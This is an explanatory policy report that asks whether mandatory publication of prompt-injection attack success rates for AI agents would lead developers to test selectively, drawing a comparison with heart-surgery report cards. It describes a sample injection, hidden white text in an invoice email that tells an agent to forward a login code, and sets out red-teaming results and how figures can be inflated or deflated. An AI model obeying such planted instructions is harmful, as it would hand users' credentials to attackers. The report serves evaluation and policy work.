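# Would mandatory publication of agent attack success rates cause selective testing?

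## What would be published, and why hospital report cards are the comparison

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as browsing, running code or sending email. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can hide instructions for the agent in a web page, file or message. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. A few developers test how often it works against their own agents and voluntarily publish the results. If a law required publication, developers would have a new reason to care how the number looks, and they might start to pick easier attacks, test fewer products or adjust the figures in their favour.

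In a similar case in medicine, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rates after heart surgery in 1990. Researchers have argued ever since about whether surgeons responded by operating better or by avoiding the patients most likely to die. The comparison has a major limitation because a developer can write the test itself, whereas a hospital can only choose among existing patients.

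### A booby-trapped email

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to go through her morning email and answer anything about scheduling. One message looks like an invoice. It also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background below the total, to find the latest login code in her inbox and forward it to an outside address. She doesn't see the instruction, but the agent reads it. If the agent forwards the code, the attack has succeeded.

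The weakness comes from how developers build agents, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI systems, describes in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). An agent generally receives its developer's trusted instructions and the outside data as one combined input, so no hard barrier separates an instruction from text that merely looks like one. The model has to tell them apart, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

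To measure how often such attacks succeed, a tester builds many scenarios. Each scenario CAISI used pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task planted by the attacker, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The attack success rate can be accurately reported as a share of either attempts or scenarios. Suppose a tester writes 100 emails containing malicious instructions and sends each to the agent ten times. The agent follows the instructions in 30 of the 1,000 attempts, and those 30 involve 20 different emails. The rate is 3% of attempts, or 20% of scenarios if an email counts as a success when the attack worked at least once.

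The attack suite is the whole set of attacks and scenarios. Its attacks may be fixed, meaning they are written in advance and left unchanged, or adaptive, meaning the attacker revises them after watching how this particular agent behaves. A tester also has to pick a surface, the setting in which the agent meets untrusted content. The surface is an inbox in this example, but it could be a browser or a code repository. Safeguards are the filters and monitors that a developer places around a model in a product. A filter might remove the white text before the model reads it, so the product can score better than the model alone. Developers who publish attack success rates usually put them in a system card, the document that reports their tests of a model at release.

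### What the law requires in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice for them. None of the four requires a developer to publish how often prompt injections succeed.

The state laws share most of their wording. California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that releases a new one must publish a transparency report, which need only give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. Under the statute, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously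 injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and only along certain routes, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that no human meaningfully supervises. The theft of a login code falls far below that threshold. A developer could conclude that hijacked agents might one day cause harm on that scale, and it would then have to publish a summary of its assessment, but not an attack success rate. Going further is, in the statute's words, "encouraged, but not required".

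New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same list of contents. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's law differs in its rulemaking clause, which lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider additional publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. New York might therefore be able to require injection figures through regulation alone, although developers could object that the Act focuses on catastrophic risk and does not cover stolen login codes.

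Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

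An injection mandate would seem to need this kind of audit, but the auditor checks compliance only with the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, which requires no injection figure. That section does require a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so a developer that promised injection testing in its framework would presumably have to show the auditor that it had done some. However, developers write their own frameworks and can leave that promise out.

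Under the European code, by contrast, most of the information goes to a regulator. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced general-purpose models. A developer that signs up to it sends the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model, including all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce those risks. Every signatory must consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Prompt injection is not one of them, though a signatory might well examine it when assessing one of the four. The code is also voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code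 of Practice*, 2025).

Several bills before the US Congress come closer to covering agents, but none specifically requires a published attack success rate. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes two of them. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for deploying agents securely, including ways to evaluate their security, but the standards would be voluntary for most organisations. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents, and *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (CBS News, 2026) adds that Warner also wants a federal registry of trusted agents. A vetting body could ask for injection tests, but that would not oblige companies to publish the results. A bipartisan Senate bill on AI transparency would have the Federal Trade Commission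 enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), and those disclosures could in principle include injection figures.

In January 2026, the US government's CAISI asked in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities if they were mandatory or public. Publishing the attacks themselves clearly could. Publishing only the success rate would help an attacker much less, though it might suggest which agent to try first.

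No such mandate exists, so this report assumes one that requires every developer of a widely used agent to publish an attack success rate at each release. The developer chooses the attack suite, the surfaces, the safeguards and the way of counting. A careful legislature would probably fix some of these, and whether that would help is a question for later. The bare version comes first because it leaves the most room for selective testing, which means choosing attacks, scope or adjustments to get a better published figure.

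### Report cards for heart surgery

In health policy, a report card is a public table of outcomes by hospital or surgeon. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, credit New York with the first compulsory scheme for heart surgery and date it to 1989, after administrative data had shown large differences in results between providers. The state began collecting records for the scheme that year and published the first figures in December 1990. These figures covered coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. New York at first published results only by hospital. It released figures for named surgeons a year later, after the newspaper *Newsday* had sued for them. Pennsylvania published its first bypass report in 1992, covering both hospitals and surgeons.

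Neither state could simply print raw death rates. A hospital that takes the frailest patients will lose more of them, however good its surgeons are. The remedy is risk adjustment. A statistician takes the records of all bypass patients in the state and fits a model that predicts each patient's chance of dying from age, heart function, other illnesses and so on. Adding up those chances over one hospital's patients gives the number of deaths to expect there if the hospital performed at the state's average standard. The published figure is then

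**risk-adjusted rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × overall rate**

where the overall rate is the death rate for the whole state.

For example, in a state where 3% of bypass patients die, hospital A might operate on 500 people and lose 20, a raw rate of 4%. Because its patients were frail, the model predicted 25 deaths, so its risk-adjusted rate is 20 ÷ 25 × 3%, or 2.4%. Hospital B also operates on 500 people and loses 10, a raw rate of 2%. But its patients were fairly healthy and the model predicted 8 deaths, so its adjusted rate is 10 ÷ 8 × 3%, or 3.75%. Hospital A gets the better score despite having twice as many deaths, as it should if the model is right.

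Under this formula, a hospital could also lower its rate by recording more of its patients' illnesses. If Hospital B starts recording every trace of lung disease and diabetes, and its expected deaths rise from 8 to 10, its rate drops to 3.0% with the same patients and the same ten deaths.

Turning patients away is a subtler move. Suppose Hospital A declines ten people, each with a 20% chance of death according to the model. If the model is right, observed and expected deaths both fall by two, to 18 and 23, and the hospital's rate hardly changes (18 ÷ 23 × 3% = 2.35%). But if the surgeons can see risks that the records miss, and five of the ten would have died, observed deaths fall to 15, expected deaths still fall to 23, and the rate drops to just under 2.0%. With good risk adjustment, refusing patients therefore lowers the rate mainly when the surgeon can see risks that the model misses.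 A surgeon who merely distrusts the model may refuse them anyway.

Vehicle emissions testing is a closer comparison in one way, since the manufacturer prepares the car for the test, but the evidence on hospital report cards is better. Publication began on known dates, in some states and not in others, and independent records exist of patients whom the published tables left out. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, took advantage of this with national data on elderly patients. They found that report cards led providers to select patients, and also that patients and hospitals became better matched. Leivaditis and colleagues conclude that public reporting is associated with modest improvements in some clinical outcomes.

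### From patients to attacks

Each of the three feared responses to mandatory publication of injection success rates has a counterpart in heart surgery. The most obvious response is to test with easier attacks. A developer could drop the white-text invoice from its test suite and keep old, crude injections that current models recognise at once, much as a surgeon might decline a patient who looks likely to die.

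A developer could also narrow the scope by publishing an attack success rate for the browser but not for the email connector. Similarly, a surgeon could treat a risky patient with a procedure that the report card does not count.

In the last response, favourable adjustment, the developer keeps the same test but presents the result more favourably. It might describe an ordinary set of attacks as the work of determined experts, so that a middling rate looks good. Hospital B did the equivalent when it recorded more illness, a practice known in health care as upcoding.

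| Hospital report cards | Agent testing |
|---|---|
| Hospital or surgeon | Developer |
| Patient who has the operation | Attack scenario in the suite |
| Death after surgery | Attack that reaches its goal |
| Death rate | Attack success rate, by attempts or by scenarios |
| Recorded risk of the patient | Declared difficulty of the attack |
| Expected rate | No accepted equivalent |
| Patient selection | Easier attacks |
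| Treatment outside the reported procedures | Surfaces or products left out of the test |
| Upcoding | Overstated difficulty, or another favourable adjustment |

The blank opposite "expected rate" in the table is important. New York decided which operation counted, what counted as a death and which risk factors went into the model. Under the bare mandate, the developer would make all the corresponding decisions, and the published figure would be like an unadjusted death rate from a hospital that had also chosen its own definition of death.

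The developer's power to write the test makes this worse. A patient whom one hospital refuses is still ill, may go to another, and appears in insurance records, which is how Dranove and colleagues were able to look for selection. Refusing also loses the hospital a fee, and someone has to tell the patient. There is no such record of an attack that a developer never wrote, and leaving it out costs nothing and may even save money.

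The choice of attacks can greatly change the measured success rate, as CAISI found when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. It used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces and tools built by researchers at ETH Zurich. In the simulated office, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this particular model, using some of the user tasks for practice and holding back others for the test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks. The model is now old, so these percentages are no guide to the agents of late 2026. But changing only the attacks on the same model raised the success rate about sevenfold, and it is hard to see how a hospital could change its risk-adjusted death rate that much by choosing its patients.

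The same experiment also shows an advantage over medicine, since an outside tester with access to an agent can run a harder suite against it the next day and publish the difference. Nobody can repeat a patient's operation to find out whether another surgeon would have done better. Hospital evidence may therefore understate how much a developer can improve the look of its figure, and it probably also understates how easily someone else could detect this.

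## How one agent can have many attack success rates

CAISI's sevenfold increase in attack success rate came from changing the attacks. A developer can change its reported rate by at least as much with the same model and attacks, by choosing which settings to test and how to count the results.

In May 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that included a browser test. Professional attackers had looked for injections that worked against an earlier model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic tried these on the new model, making ten attempts in each of 129 web environments, or scenarios. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked. Anthropic ran the test with and without safeguards, and with and without "thinking", a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

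| Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser | Scenarios with at least one success | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, thinking on | 62.8% | 31.5% |
| No safeguards, thinking off | 46.5% | 17.8% |
| Safeguards, thinking on | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Safeguards, thinking off | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All eight figures are accurate. Anthropic published the whole table, but under the bare mandate a developer could publish any one figure and omit the other seven.

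### Attempts and scenarios

In the top row, 62.8% is 81 of the 129 environments, and 31.5% is about 400 of the 1,290 attempts. Both figures are valid, but they apply to different attackers. Someone who can plant a single instruction on a single page has roughly a 31.5% chance of succeeding, while someone who can try ten versions has roughly a 62.8% chance.

The two figures together also show that the successes were spread unevenly across environments. All ten attempts failed in 48 environments, and about half of the attempts in the other 81 succeeded (31.5 ÷ 62.8).

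Counting successes by attempt or by scenario can even change which model looks safer. Anthropic also ran a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts in each. With thinking on and no safeguards, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 2.34% against Opus 4.7, so the newer model looks three times as easy to hijack. But attacks succeeded at least once in 23 of the 40 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 24 on Opus 4.7, which makes the newer model look slightly better. A difference of one scenario is noise, but a developer who wants to advertise an improvement might not mention that.

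Even a clearly labelled rate can mislead. The May system card gives the 7.03% as the rate for "1 attempt". Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, published later in 2026, gives the same 7.03% as the share of all attempts that succeeded, with 200 attempts per scenario. If the attacker learns as it goes, its first attempt is probably less likely to succeed than its average attempt, so the two rates should differ.

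Other developers use different units. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, where higher is better. VentureBeat warned readers against putting that score on the same scale as Anthropic's 31.5%.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

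**chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

Even an attack that rarely works will probably succeed at least once if it is tried enough times. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts.

Real agents don't follow the formula so neatly. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 included results from a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. Willison (2025) transcribed the chart in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*: attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The formula predicts the rate fairly well at ten attempts but badly at a hundred.

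| Attempts | Published rate | Formula with p = 4.7% | 63% of scenarios at p = 7.5%, the rest unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The gap arises because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. The formula assumes that each attempt has a 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, so almost all scenarios would be broken within a hundred attempts. The last column instead assumes that 37% of scenarios can't be broken and that attempts on the others succeed 7.5% of the time. The average for a single attempt is still 4.7%, but extra attempts make no difference in the scenarios that can't be broken.

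That mixture fits well, but it doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are safe. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that difficulty varies smoothly, with many very hard scenarios and few impossible ones. In that model, the share of unbroken scenarios eventually shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. For Opus 4.5, it fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37.0% at a hundred. If it kept falling at that pace, attackers would succeed in about 79% of scenarios after a thousand attempts, whereas under the two-group mixture their success rate would stay at 63%. The three published figures aren't enough to tell which model is right.

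Feng and colleagues tested their method on jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its own rules, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same for prompt injection. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. So a developer that finds 1,000 attempts too expensive could still give a decent estimate from 100.

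They also found that the order of two attack methods can flip. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had the lower success rate at a single attempt but the higher one by the fifteenth. Agents could swap places in the same way. For example, attempts against agent A might succeed 2% of the time in every scenario, while attempts against agent B succeed half the time in a tenth of scenarios and never in the rest. At one attempt, the attack success rate is 2% for A and 5% for B. At a hundred attempts, attackers break A in 87% of scenarios and B in only 10%. A's developer would therefore prefer to report the rate at one attempt, and B's developer the rate at a hundred.

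Researchers have already made this kind of mismatched comparison without a mandate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a jailbreak study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study used one response per request for the rival but the best of 392 for its own method. Over 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a set of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, 50 times each and with the randomness turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of them.

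A developer may also have sound reasons to change the number of attempts. Gray Swan's older benchmark allowed 100 attempts, and the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 with thinking on reached 9.6%. The replacement that Anthropic used for Opus 5 allows only 15, and the rate against Opus 4.8 is 5.5%. The attacks are different, so the lower rate doesn't show an improvement. Anthropic explains that its models had nearly maxed out the old benchmark and that the new one separates models better at low attempt counts. That seems reasonable, but a developer with worse motives could give the same explanation.

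### Safeguards on or off

Safeguards made the largest difference in the browser test, cutting the rate from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5% with thinking on. According to VentureBeat, the 0.5% rate applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and companies that build on the model through its programming interface don't get those safeguards. For those companies, 31.5% is the better guide unless they add their own protection.

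The attack success rate "with safeguards" can also depend on which safeguards were tested. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that 8.0% of the browser attacks encountered succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with its new ones. A developer could accurately publish only "8.0% without safeguards" and "1.4% with safeguards", but customers still using the old safeguards would get almost none of that reduction.

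The Opus 5 system card reports another test of Opus 4.8 in the same 129 browser environments, this time with a stronger set of safeguards called auto mode. Auto mode combines detectors that flag suspicious incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Attackers broke one environment with thinking on, down from five in May, and one with thinking off, up from zero. The slight increase with thinking off is probably due to chance.

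When a test has few scenarios, the success rates per attempt and per scenario can move in opposite directions. In a test where Opus 4.8 operated a computer's graphical interface with thinking on, safeguards reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 7.14% to 5.11%. But the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded rose from 7 of 14 to 8 of 14. Anthropic traced the increase to a single scenario, in which none of 200 attempts succeeded without safeguards and one of 200 succeeded with them. A reader who saw only the rate per scenario might conclude that the safeguards had made the agent easier to attack.

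### What zero out of 129 means

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this in its opening paragraph. The result is good, but it can't show that the true rate is zero.

If attackers can break a share q of such environments, the chance that all 129 withstand attack is (1 − q)^129. This chance is about 5% when q is 2.3%, and smaller when q is larger. The upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 2.3% at 95% confidence, so the result is compatible with anything from no breakable environments to about one in 43.

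A developer could make the limit look ten times tighter by counting 1,290 attempts instead, which gives about 0.23%. That would be wrong, because the ten attempts in one environment tend to succeed or fail together. In the earlier Opus 4.8 results, half of the attempts worked in some environments and none worked in others.

Even the 2.3% limit holds only if the environments are independent of one another and resemble what the agent will meet in use. I see no strong reason to assume either, because Anthropic curated the environments and warned in May that attacks developed against Opus 4.7 might miss weaknesses particular to newer models. The limit also applies only to ten attempts per environment, so an attacker who tries more times might do better.

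A zero also reveals little about the model itself. Without safeguards, attackers broke 11 of the 129 environments on Opus 5 with thinking on, and 71 on another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. With auto mode, they broke none on either model.

### What counts as a success

The simplest way to score an attack is to check what the agent did. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used AgentDojo's built-in checks, which inspect the simulated workplace afterwards to see, for example, whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. The tester must still choose the right change to look for. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) counts a success only when the agent carries out the specific malicious action, and separately records any change to the environment. The broader measure also counts harmless actions, so it can overstate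 the danger.

An agent's attack success rate can also depend on how long the tester watches. That paper studies injections that lie dormant until a later trigger. A tester who stops watching after the agent first reads the injection would record a failed attack, even if the agent obeys it one turn later.

Some harms are hard to check with code. For example, a program that searches for the exact text of a secret would miss an agent leaking it in its own words. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses fixed checks where possible and a language model as judge when the meaning matters. It also considers whether an outcome counts as an injection at all. A résumé may call the applicant a security expert, even falsely, because applicants are entitled to describe themselves, but it is an attack if it tells the recruiter's agent to hire the applicant. A developer that defined injection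 differently would get a different attack success rate from the same runs.

Judges often disagree about partial successes. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judging methods to the same 14,560 agent runs. The methods gave similar rates of complete success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but the first counted another 2.0% of runs as partial compliance and the second counted another 7.3%. The attack success rate therefore ranged from 5.3% to 12.6%, depending on the judging method and whether partial compliance was included.

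In a more extreme case from jailbreak research, Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful on 96.0% of requests. A language model that also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing counted it as successful on 2.7%. The researchers looked at 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

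A judge can also be equally accurate on two agents and still make one look easier to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which attacks truly succeed half of the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On one system, the judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the measured rate is 60%. On the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

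Extra attempts make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags one failed attempt in 200, then after a hundred attempts per scenario it will report at least one success in about 39% of the scenarios where no attack succeeded. For its browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a judge that it knew might raise false alarms, and accepted this because the judge missed almost no real successes. That choice makes the agent look worse than it is. A developer under a mandate would have a reason to prefer a judge that misses real successes, because that would make its agent look safer.

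The usual yes-or-no count also leaves out how many queries an attack took. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a version that gives full credit for a success on the first query and progressively less for later ones. This would help distinguish an agent that fails on the first query from one that fails only after several. It would also lower the published figure whenever attackers needed more than one query, so developers should have to disclose switching to it.

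### Which runs are left out

An agent can't obey an instruction that it never reads. Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 therefore counted successes as a share of the injections that the model actually encountered. This is sensible if the aim is to measure resistance, but it can rank two agents differently than a share of all injections planted would. Suppose testers plant 1,000 injections for each agent. The first agent reads all of them and obeys 50, so its rate is 5% on either measure. The second gets lost, reads only 400 and obeys 40. Its rate is worse than the first agent's as a share of injections read (10%), but better as a share of those planted (4%). For Opus 5, Anthropic avoided the problem by choosing environments in which the model always sees the attack.

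Testers also discard runs that seem to have malfunctioned. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* excludes runs in which a model mostly failed to produce usable tool calls at the start. Such a model would look safe only because it couldn't do anything. However, a developer that decides for itself which runs malfunctioned could discard successful attacks by labeling them malfunctions.

Sometimes a test's rules limit how many successes count. Gray Swan ran a one-week contest for Anthropic in which people won prizes for hijacking Opus 4.8 and other models. Each contestant could submit only one successful attack per scenario on each model, but the published rate was a share of all attempts. Someone who failed nine times and then found an attack that worked every time would add only one success in ten attempts. The limit makes sense for awarding prizes, but it lowers the published rate.

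### What a published figure has to state

Nguyen and colleagues recommend explicit definitions of success, equal numbers of attempts and tested judges. Chouldechova and colleagues add that testers should report a judge's accuracy separately for each system. For agents, a figure would need to come with at least the following before anyone could compare it with another:

- whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios, with the raw counts;
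- the number of attempts per scenario, and whether the attacker could learn from earlier ones;
- the model's settings and the exact safeguards, with a second figure for the model without them;
- the rule for success, including partial success, and the judge's error rates on this agent;
- the number of runs left out, and why;
- the attack suite and the surfaces, because identical counting rules can't make an easy test comparable with a hard one.

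## Did surgeons and hospitals turn away sicker patients?

Some American doctors turned away sicker patients, and many of them admitted it in surveys. It is much less clear how many patients they refused, or whether the refusals did more harm than report cards did good. The most complete British study found no sign of refusals. Much of the disagreement arises from which patients the researchers counted, because a patient whom no surgeon accepts does not appear in a table of surgical deaths.

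### Why refuse a patient if the figures allow for risk?

Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why surgeons might still turn away very sick patients, even though risk adjustment should remove the temptation by giving surgeons credit for the extra risk.

The simplest reason a surgeon might turn away very sick patients, even when death rates are adjusted for risk, is that a doctor knows more about a patient than the statistician does. The state's records might show that someone has diabetes but not how severe it is. Suppose a surgeon has operated on 100 patients and two died, which is also the number of deaths expected under the state's risk model. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.0. The surgeon then accepts ten very sick patients whose true risk of death is 50%, but whose risk according to the model is 40%. On average five of them die, compared with an expected four. The totals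 are now 7 observed deaths and 6 expected deaths, so the ratio rises to about 1.17. In a state where 3% of patients die, the surgeon's published rate goes from 3.0% to 3.5%, although the surgeon is no worse than before.

Taking the same ten patients would improve the surgeon's ratio if the model overestimated their risk. At a predicted risk of 60%, expected deaths would be 8 and the ratio would fall to 7 ÷ 8, or about 0.88. So surgeons have this reason to refuse the sickest patients only if the model underestimates those patients' risk, or if surgeons believe that it does. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* describes the same problem for cardiologists, who know that taking the hardest cases will make them look incompetent if a model underestimates the risk.

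Weak surgeons have another reason to turn away sicker patients, which applies even if the model is right on average. Suppose a good surgeon loses 1% of healthy patients and 10% of frail ones, a weak surgeon loses 1.2% and 20%, and the model predicts 1.1% and 15%. If each operates on 100 healthy and 20 frail patients, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 0.73 for the good surgeon and 1.27 for the weak one. If the weak surgeon stops taking frail patients, their ratio drops to 1.09, which is close to average. Dranove and colleagues offer evidence that skill matters more for sick patients, which they describe as circumstantial. It includes a finding that sick patients will travel further and pay more to reach a good hospital.

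AI agents can also get similar results on an easy test, as Opus 5 and Mythos 5 did after Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards. The developer of a weaker agent would therefore gain most from a test that almost every agent can pass.

The last reason to turn away sicker patients is fear of bad luck. A few unexpected deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of the table and ruin their reputation, while a few unexpected survivals don't help as much. Dranove and colleagues argue that a surgeon's results depend more on luck, good or bad, when patients are sicker, especially if the surgeon operates on few people.

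Whether they do depends on how people read the figures. If the surgeon with 100 patients at 2% risk adds ten at 40%, and the model is right about all of them, the standard deviation of the gap between observed and expected deaths grows from about 1.4 to 2.1 deaths. But New York's formula uses the ratio of observed to expected deaths, and the chance of at least twice the expected deaths falls from about 14% to under 1%, because the surgeon now has six expected deaths instead of two. A surgeon who understood the formula and trusted the model would have little to fear from the ten patients, though one who worried about the number of deaths might refuse them anyway.

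### New York and Pennsylvania, 1987–1994

To test whether selection happened, Dranove and colleagues needed a group of heart patients whom surgeons couldn't refuse, so they chose people who had just had a heart attack. Because a heart attack is an emergency, survivors nearly always enter the first hospital they reach, and report cards should not affect who is in the group. Bypass surgery, by contrast, is usually planned, which gives surgeons time to choose their patients.

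The data came from Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, and covered about 1.77 million heart-attack patients and 970,000 bypass patients from 1987 to 1994. The researchers measured how sick patients were before treatment by their hospital spending in the previous year and, separately, by the number of days they spent in hospital. Both measures come from insurance claims, so a surgeon could not change them by recording more illnesses.

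They then compared the trend in New York and Pennsylvania with the trend in other states. Bypass surgery was spreading to healthier patients across the country, and in a simple before-and-after comparison, that change would also have looked like an effect of report cards.

| Average hospital spending in the year before admission | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
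| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Bypass patients, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |
| Heart-attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart-attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Bypass patients in the two states with report cards became healthier relative to those in other states, while heart-attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere. With controls for the type of hospital, the estimated relative fall in bypass patients' severity was 3.7% to 5.3%. The estimate depends on the measure of sickness and on whether New York's report card counts from 1991 or from 1993, by which time the state had also named surgeons.

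The fall in how sick bypass patients were occurred mainly at hospitals that don't train doctors. At teaching hospitals, the severity of bypass patients stayed about the same, and heart-attack patients became sicker on average. Dranove and colleagues consider this a benefit of report cards, because teaching hospitals are probably better at treating difficult cases.

Average severity can fall either because surgeons turn away sick patients or because they operate on more healthy ones. To separate the two, the researchers looked at what happened to heart-attack patients over the following year. Report cards raised the chance of a bypass by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, the bypass rate hardly changed in the main analysis, but it fell by about one percentage point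 when the researchers used only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey for comparison.

The decline in treatment for sicker patients was clearer for angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a balloon passed through a blood vessel. Their angioplasty rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, from 8.8%. This is surprising because the two states' report cards covered bypass surgery, and surgeons who wanted to protect their bypass results could have sent risky patients for angioplasty instead. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatments for very sick people. Patients also waited longer, with fewer having a bypass or an angioplasty within a day of admission.

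Sicker heart-attack patients then did worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, compared with an average rate of 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks rose by roughly half a point, compared with 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but not significantly in the other. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Hospital spending rose by 3% to 4% for the average patient. The researchers concluded that report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

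The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that the mix of patients changed. Even if every missed angioplasty had caused a readmission for heart failure, that would account for at most 1.7 of the two extra points. Dranove and colleagues think other changes in care, which the claims data don't record, probably contributed. If so, it is hard to be sure report cards caused all of those changes. The data also cover at most the first four years of either scheme, and the researchers warn that surgeons may respond better over time, for example by improving their skills or no longer performing the operation.

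### What doctors told researchers

Surveys give more direct evidence of refusals. Schneider and Epstein surveyed heart specialists in Pennsylvania for a 1996 paper. According to Dranove and colleagues, 63% of the surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. The cardiologists' answer is useful because they were describing refusals they had encountered, and had less reason to hide them.

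In 1997 researchers sent an anonymous questionnaire to all 150 heart surgeons in New York, and 104 replied. *Public reporting of surgical mortality* (Burack, 1999) reports that 62% of them had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, mainly because of public reporting. Yet 70% said their practice had not changed. At least 32% must have given both answers, presumably because they didn't regard a refusal or two as a change in practice.

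In the 62% figure, a surgeon who refused one patient in a year counts as much as one who refused twenty, so the survey can't show how many patients went without surgery. Refusals were more common among surgeons who had practised for less than ten years and those who did fewer than 100 operations a year. The second finding is consistent with a fear of bad luck, since one death raises a surgeon's death rate more when they do fewer operations. When asked which statistical method the state used, 60% of the surgeons chose the wrong answer, so many of them may have refused patients whom the method would have treated fairly.

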